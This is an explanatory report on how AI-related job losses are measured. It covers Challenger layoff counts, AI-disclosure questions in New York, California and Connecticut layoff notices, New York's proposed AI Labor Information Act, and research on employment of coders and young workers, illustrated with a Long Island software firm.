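Most headline figures for AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. Its sources include public statements and government filings, according to the trade publication HR Dive. *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring economic welfare, calls these reports the only long-running US series on layoffs that employers attribute to AI.

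From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Newsweek). The number rose to 2.6 times its 2025 level. AI's share rose faster, from under 5%, because total announced cuts fell 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If the total hadn't fallen, AI's share would have been about 12%. The 2025 total was unusually high because of DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, which accounted for 293,753 planned layoffs that year (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026, *Challenger Report December 2025*).

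The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May (CME Group, 2026), about 40% of that month's total. From August to October, the published totals imply only about 8,600 AI cuts, or 6% of all cuts. In November, AI's share was back up to 28%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). A few large announcements probably explain most of the variation, since AI tools didn't get worse in August and then improve in November.

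Employers' choice of words matters even more. In the first half of 2025, they explicitly attributed just 75 cuts to AI and about 20,000 to automation and other technology. HR Dive reported that Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that employers had put some AI cuts down to a "technological update". In October 2025 alone, employers cited AI for 31,039 cuts. The tools improved that year, but not enough to explain such a large rise. Many employers must have become more willing to name AI, whether or not it was the real cause. The increase from 2025 to 2026 is therefore a risky measure of how much more work AI is doing.

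A job cut in these figures may not mean that someone lost a job. CME Group, which publishes summaries of the data, warns that some cuts are to unfilled or planned posts, that cuts may take months, and that some may never happen. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November 2026 that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where it is based, had 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so the November count probably includes years of planned cuts.

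According to Giella, Andy Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI again in November as a reason for job cuts, and were connecting it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". This suggests that many of the November cuts were based on what employers expect AI to do rather than what it already does.

The count is good evidence of which employers name AI, when they do so and how many jobs they say they will cut. It doesn't distinguish between the five meanings in the table, and it could be too high or too low, because AI washing raises it and reluctance to name AI lowers it. It also leaves out most cuts that nobody announces. If Xogito went from 200 people to 100 by not replacing those who left, the count would probably not include those 100 jobs.

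### What the law makes employers disclose

State governments have tried to get better answers by adding questions about AI to the notices that employers file before large layoffs. These rules build on the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff but doesn't require them to provide information about AI.

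New York requires more notice than the federal government and applies its law to smaller employers. A firm with at least 50 full-time employees in the state must file a WARN notice 90 days before a mass layoff. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect information about technology as well, and since March 2025 the process has worked like this:

1. The employer fills in the notice online and gives a reason for the layoffs, such as economic conditions or the loss of a contract.
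2. The form asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and the employer ticks a box if it did.
3. An employer who ticks the box goes to another screen and specifies whether the technology was AI or something else, as TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State* describes.

No employer seems to have ticked the box for AI. Nearly a year after the change, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices covering almost 28,300 employees, and none had named AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reported that these employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported that there was still no such notice in May 2026, and in December Newsweek again reported none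 for the first year. If employers had named AI for the same share of jobs as in Challenger's national count for 2025, they would have named it for about 1,300 of the 28,300.

One explanation is that the question is badly designed. Lawyers disagree about whether employers have to answer it. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory, but National Law Review points out that the state changed the form without changing the law, so employers may think the question is optional. The state also hasn't explained what counts as automation or whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs, so a manager who isn't sure can leave the box empty without obviously lying.

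The other explanation is that AI hasn't caused many large layoffs in New York. In an August survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, very few said that AI had led them to lay people off, though some had reduced hiring because of it, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Firms have less reason to hide AI layoffs in a survey than in a notice that journalists read, so the empty checkbox may be more accurate than it seems. But a form about layoffs wouldn't show whether firms are using AI to hire less.

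California will ask a similar question under Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Employers will have to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Unlike New York, California put the question into the law itself, which makes it harder to treat as optional. The law doesn't change which employers have to file, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). It takes effect in July 2027, so there is no evidence from it yet, but the state will publish quarterly summaries after that.

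Connecticut, the third state Newsweek names, requires employers who file WARN notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. The requirement comes from the Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026. The act took effect in October 2026, so notices have had little time to accumulate. A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor.

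### New York's AI Labor Information Act

New York's legislature has also passed the AI Labor Information Act, a much broader rule that would apply whether or not a company had layoffs. It would cover publicly traded companies that do business in the state and other businesses there with more than 50 employees. By 1 March each year, they would have to estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many had lost or gained hours because of it, and how many people they had hired. Layoff notices don't cover posts left unfilled, but companies would also have to estimate how many posts they had chosen not to refill because of AI, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026).

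The labour department would publish the results by industry, region and business size, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Readers might therefore learn how many jobs AI had replaced at software firms in general, but not at any particular firm.

The Act passed in June 2026 by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). George Borrello, a Republican senator who voted against it, objected to the $500-a-day fine for not reporting and asked, "how do we really know AI is impacting it?" He wasn't sure whether using ChatGPT for an advertisement instead of hiring someone would count. His question is fair, because estimating how many people a firm would have employed without AI takes the same guesswork as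 the example of 25, 40 or 100 jobs, and two similar firms could report very different numbers in good faith.

Hochul had not acted on the Act by 4 September 2026, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), and news searches up to early December found no report of a signature or veto. Newsweek's article of 3 December describes New York's checkbox without mentioning the Act, so the Act still appears to be awaiting a decision. This wouldn't be unusual, because New York's governors often receive bills in batches near the end of the year. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* suggests that Hochul might sign it in exchange for an amendment delaying the first reports, which are due on 1 March 2027. In November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required warnings to users that AI can be wrong,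 according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

### From 200 people to 100 without a notice

A software firm could halve its staff without filing any notice in New York. The state mainly defines a mass layoff as the loss, within 30 days, of either 250 or more full-time employees or at least 25 who make up at least 33% of the employees at the site. A firm of 200 can't reach the first threshold.

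Suppose all 200 employees work full-time at one office in Plainview. Laying off 100 of them in a month would require a notice, but the firm could avoid one by splitting the cut into two rounds over a little more than three months. It could first lay off 65 people, just under the 33% threshold of 66, and then 35 of the remaining 135, or 26%. The rounds would have to be more than 90 days apart, because smaller layoffs within 90 days of each other can count as one, and the firm couldn't close a whole office or operating unit. Federal law wouldn't require a notice either, since it also uses a threshold of one third of the site for layoffs of this size.

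The table lists other ways a company could lose 100 employees. The last column is a best guess, because the AI Labor Information Act isn't in force and the state would still have to write the forms.

| How the firm shrinks | New York WARN notice? | Reported under the AI Labor Information Act? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 employees in Plainview laid off in one month | Yes | Yes, if the firm attributes the cut to AI |
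| 65 laid off, then 35 more than 90 days later | No | Yes, if the firm attributes the cut to AI |
| 100 leave over several years and the firm doesn't replace them | No | Yes, as posts not refilled because of AI |
| 40 employees in New York and 160 abroad, 100 laid off in one month | No, as fewer than 50 are in the state | Unclear |
| 100 employees and 100 contractors, whose contracts all end | No | Probably not |

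Several of these conditions probably apply to Xogito, whose 200 people included staff abroad and perhaps contractors. New York can count people who work from home if they are based at an office in the state, but it wouldn't count a programmer in South America with no connection to the Plainview office. If Xogito never had 50 full-time employees in New York, it could have laid off everyone there without filing a notice. Finding no notice from Xogito in the state's register would therefore be very weak evidence that it hadn't shrunk.

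*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that coding agents and similar systems are more likely to reduce staff gradually than in mass layoffs, and that WARN thresholds miss gradual reductions. Another New York bill, which National Law Review described in May 2026, defines a "technological displacement" as job losses, or a reduction in hours equal to at least 25% of total workforce time, within any 12 months and largely because of AI or automation. Employers would have to give notice and keep affected staff on for 90 days or retrain them. If the 25% threshold also applies to job losses, the bill would cover the two rounds of layoffs in Plainview, but not a firm that loses 15% of its staff each year and doesn't replace them. The obligations would also give employers a much stronger reason to say that AI wasn't responsible.

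### Altera's notice

Altera Digital Health could not avoid the rules in any of these ways when it planned to lay off 133 people in Melville, a few miles from Plainview. They were employees at one office, and the company was laying them off over three months rather than waiting for them to leave. It filed a WARN notice in late October 2026, and Ocasio reported on it in Newsday a few days later.

Altera gave "contract expiration", not AI, as the reason for the layoffs. It sells electronic health record systems to hospitals, and was the hospital business of Allscripts until 2022. In early 2023 Northwell Health, the state's largest private employer, announced that it would switch from Allscripts to a competitor, Epic, as part of a $1.2 billion modernisation. Newsday did not confirm that the expired contract was Northwell's, but it is the obvious candidate. If so, Northwell had chosen another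 supplier before AI could do much of Altera's work, and AI probably had little to do with the layoffs.

But a contract firm could also accurately answer "contract expiration" if a client had left to build its own software with AI. The state would then know that a contract had ended, but not why. Someone would have to ask the client whether AI was the reason.

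## What has happened to software jobs

After telling Newsday that AI would let him halve his staff, Spathis talked about "societal disruption" and people who cannot reskill. US employment data don't show disruption on that scale. The number of people who write software for a living was still growing in early 2026, though more slowly than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People in their early twenties have done much worse, because employers are hiring fewer of them for the jobs in which AI is most useful.

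### Where a hundred programmers could go

A firm can halve its staff with little effect on total employment. Suppose Xogito lets 100 programmers go. Clients that now build their own software hire 30 of them, and other software firms with growing orders hire 40. Another 20 move into other kinds of work, and 10 stay unemployed. The number of people working in software falls by 30, and total employment falls by only 10.

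This depends on other employers having vacancies. If every contract firm gets the same tools and cuts its staff in the same year, far fewer of the 100 will find software jobs. Those who do may have to accept lower pay, which employment totals don't show. We can use national data to check whether many firms have made such cuts at once, but not whether Xogito could manage with half its people.

### Coders in the United States

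In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to track "coders", their term for people in occupations where programming is an important skill. The largest of these occupations is software developer, with 1.4% of US employment in 2022. Computer programmers, counted separately, made up 0.3%. Coders as a whole make up about 3.7% of US workers, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

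Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimate that coder employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT came out. After three years, that would leave about 9% fewer coders than if the old trend had continued. The shortfall is about a third of one per cent of all US jobs, so it would be easy to miss in the national total.

About 40% of coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry that includes much contract software work (The Decoder reproduced a table from the study that puts the share at 33%). The number of US coders rose, but it would have fallen by 16% to 20% if every employer in that industry had halved its coders and nobody else had hired them. Cuts like the one Spathis forecast can't have been typical of contract firms by early 2026, unless other employers hired nearly everyone who left.

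The slowdown could have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and began mass layoffs in 2022, the year interest rates started to rise. To separate these causes from AI, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. For example, an industry with 1,000 workers, 450 of them coders, should have 405 coders left after shrinking by 10%. If it has only 380, something that affects coders in particular explains the loss of the other 25. They found that slow growth in the industries that employ coders did not explain the slowdown.

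This makes AI a more likely cause, but other explanations are possible. A company that cut back after hiring too many programmers, or moved its programming abroad, would end up with a smaller proportion of programmers in its US workforce too. The method could also miss some of AI's effect. If clients use AI instead of paying contract firms, those firms may lose managers and salespeople along with programmers, which would look like an ordinary industry slump in the calculation. Three points a year could therefore be too high or too low an estimate of AI's effect.

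### The 19% gap among young workers

A growing total can hide losses among particular groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such losses in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, enough to compare workers of different ages in the same occupation, which is difficult with a household survey.

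The Stanford University economists sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. That is a 19% fall relative to the less exposed occupations, compared with 15% as of July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

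A gap of about 19% can appear without any fall in total employment, so the figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers were in the more exposed occupations. If five more of every 100 had worked in less exposed occupations by 2026, the split would have gone from 57 and 43 to 52 and 48. That shift alone produces a gap of 18%, because it lowers one number and raises the other.

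Something close to this happened, as total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. Young people still did worse than every older group, where employment grew, in one case by 11%. The economists found little change in how often workers switched between exposed and less exposed occupations. But payroll records wouldn't show a switch if a graduate gave up on programming and took a first job in another occupation.

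Employers created the gap mainly by hiring less. Young workers in exposed occupations left their jobs, by choice or not, less often than before 2022, and the rate fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter about AI's effects on society, suggests that firms prefer attrition because layoffs are expensive, hurt morale, and remove knowledge the firm needs to use AI well. A firm like Xogito that stopped replacing people who left would add to the gap without laying anyone off.

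Early-career employment of software developers has fallen substantially, in line with the general pattern. In the exposed occupations that SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, has charted, employment of older workers stayed fairly stable or grew. After ChatGPT's release, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. This could happen even if employers wanted fewer young developers, because average pay rises when firms stop hiring their lowest-paid juniors.

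When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, however, their estimate for young workers hardly changed. The gap is therefore not mainly among programmers, and 19% is not the share of junior programming jobs that AI has eliminated.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The revised version tests several of their alternative explanations. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records since January 2018. Each adjustment accounts for one difference between the occupations.

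| Adjustment | How far the most exposed occupations fell behind |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| How common remote work is | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three together | 8 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on software firms.

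Education matters much more. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the comparison is partly between graduates and everyone else. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. But AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range, and quoting only one of them could mislead.

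The hiring boom explains part of the decline. By mid-2020, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones compared with 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the gain from the boom, and the other 17 came after November 2022, when the boom was already over. The gap was still widening in 2026.

The role of remote work is more disputed. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries. Once they accounted for remote work, most of AI's apparent effect on junior hiring disappeared, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found an effect of AI exposure. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently,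 one by type of role and the other by age, so neither result refutes the other.

Moving work abroad can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. But this doesn't rule it out as an explanation for programmers, whose work is easy to send abroad. A change in US tax law may also have contributed to the slowdown in coding jobs. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it, which made hiring programmers less attractive.

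The payroll data may also exaggerate the gap for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and those 2 points were within the margin of error. But in professional, information and financial services, the two figures were close, at 23 and 21 points. These sectors include firms like Xogito, so the gap is probably real for that kind of work.

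The best evidence that AI is partly responsible is that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, but showed no such pattern where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that difference. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the study, that they can't establish how much of the gap AI caused.

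### Programmers outside the United States

US employment figures would leave out many of the people Spathis was talking about. If Xogito cut 100 people who all worked abroad, those figures wouldn't change.

In Canada, coding jobs grew about as fast as other jobs between November 2022 and December 2025, according to Statistics Canada. But the gains went mainly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated. This resembles the US pattern of continued growth overall and a bad market for beginners.

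A newer Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The decline extends well beyond software. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Most of the fall in teenage employment was in shops, hotels and restaurants, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. It also found that postings for jobs more exposed to AI were still weak compared with before the pandemic, but had moved more like other postings since mid-2023. If AI were the main cause, one would expect postings for the exposed jobs to have kept falling further behind.

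The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have become less likely to find work, though workers in exposed and less exposed occupations still lose or leave their jobs at similar rates. The estimated gap in job-finding rates between the two groups grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015 to 2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. Some of that increase may predate ChatGPT, but it suggests that a programmer who loses a job now may have more trouble finding another, even if layoffs are no more common.

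Evidence from Europe also suggests that AI is affecting hiring. An Irish government report found that employers there had adjusted to AI mainly by changing whom they hired rather than by displacing existing staff, according to Gizmodo. The French Treasury reports an apparent slowdown in youth employment. It says the first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT, but warns of AI washing.

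French companies expect AI to have more of an effect in future. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 of them on AI between February and April 2026, and Genre and Parpais report that they expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Yet in a survey of firms across the euro area, manufacturers and service firms that made more use of AI tended to expect faster employment growth, according to Banque de France (2026). A company that is already growing has more money to spend on AI, so this doesn't mean that AI creates jobs.

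### Why most executives report no effect

*90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research paper for which economists surveyed company executives. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their own firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected labour productivity.

This is compatible with deep cuts at a few firms. Take 100 firms with 200 employees each. If AI changes nothing at 90 of them, while nine cut 5% of their staff and one cuts half, then 90% of executives can truthfully report no effect. Together the firms lose 190 of their 20,000 jobs, or about 1%, and more than half of those losses are at the single firm most likely to be in the news.

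Layoff counts fit this too. In Challenger's count for 2026, the job cuts that employers attributed to AI amount to fewer than one in a thousand US jobs. Gartner's finding that most companies had cut staff looks harder to reconcile with the executive survey, but Gartner covered only large companies already trying out automation, and they may have cut staff for other reasons.

The executive survey could also understate AI's effect. A manager who fills two junior vacancies instead of three may not think of it as a job lost to AI. The three-year period also includes a long stretch before coding agents were widely used, so the survey is weak evidence of how firms will use the newest tools. Its productivity finding may matter more for Spathis's forecast than its employment finding. If nearly nine in ten firms saw no productivity gain, few could have had one large enough to halve their staff.

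### Long Island

The Stanford data are broken down by region, but not for areas as small as Long Island. In the Northeast, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 13% between November 2022 and June 2026. It fell by 21% in the West and 7% in the South. In the New York Fed's August survey, AI had affected hiring in the region more than layoffs.

Local colleges had started to change their courses by the time Spathis spoke. *Long Island colleges adapt as AI redefines tech jobs* (Ocasio, 2025) reported a month after the Xogito article that Adelphi University would start a bachelor's degree in AI that autumn, and that Farmingdale State College had announced one the year before. The New York Institute of Technology had introduced a minor in AI and a concentration for computer science students. Hofstra offered a similar concentration in AI and data science.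 Stony Brook had created a Department of Technology, AI and Society and was about to admit its first students to a data science degree.

Lee Stemkoski, a professor of computer science and mathematics at Adelphi, expected fewer entry-level jobs and more advanced ones. The Stanford data so far support the first part of that prediction. A decline in entry-level jobs is a problem for a new degree, because graduates usually need such a job before they can get an advanced one. Students who began Adelphi's four-year course in autumn 2025 will normally finish in 2029, so it is too early to know whether the degree helps.

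Many of the island's smallest businesses are only beginning to use AI. *Some LI businesses embrace AI. Others want no part of it* (Dollinger, 2026), published in October, describes a training programme run by the Long Island Association, a business group, with Stony Brook University. Several hundred businesses applied, and 49 owners received $5,000 each to use AI. Other owners were wary of AI because of its effects on jobs, creativity and authenticity.

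Nationally, fewer than 20% of businesses with up to four employees used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, compared with 37% of those with at least 250, according to Census Bureau data. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 46% of small firms with employees used AI, but only 7% of those users, or about 3% of all the small employers surveyed, had fully integrated it into their business.

These businesses could become customers for cheaper software. Nemahun Vincent, who runs a tea and baked goods business largely alone, intended to spend about $1,000 of her grant on a consultant to help her plan her social media, data analysis and a system for keeping in touch with customers. She also meant to pay for Claude and Adobe software, and hoped AI would help her grow enough to hire staff. Optimists about software jobs predict this kind of new demand, but it would take a very large number of $1,000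 projects to keep 100 programmers busy. Vincent may also be able to do more of the work herself as the tools improve.

Raman Puri of SVAM told Dollinger that small businesses faced a "now or never kind of a situation". SVAM sells IT services, so Puri has an interest in convincing them of this.

### People who cannot reskill

There is little direct evidence on whether retraining works for programmers who lose their jobs to AI. Brookings, a Washington research institute, cites work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups and places are more likely to adapt if AI costs them jobs. That could help a government decide where to offer training, but it doesn't test whether the training leads to jobs. A proper test would offer training places to laid-off programmers by lottery, then compare the jobs and pay of those who won a place and those who didn't a year or two later.

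Programmers may have better prospects than most. Crane and Soto note that other occupations may have plenty of room for coders, whose skills could still be useful there. Someone who has spent ten years building payroll systems also knows a good deal about payroll. But the employer would need to value that knowledge, and the new job might pay less.

The Stanford study gives a reason to doubt that more coursework would be enough. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. The finding about young workers is weak evidence because it largely disappears when the economists account for education. But if it is right, a six-month course in a new programming language would mostly teach laid-off programmers the kind of thing AI already does well.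 Paid work on real projects would probably help more, but employers are offering it to fewer young people.

Retraining also usually starts after someone has lost a job, but much of the harm so far has fallen on people who were never hired. If Xogito shrank by not replacing people who left, its existing programmers might never need to retrain. The people affected would be the graduates it didn't hire, most of whom wouldn't know the jobs had existed.
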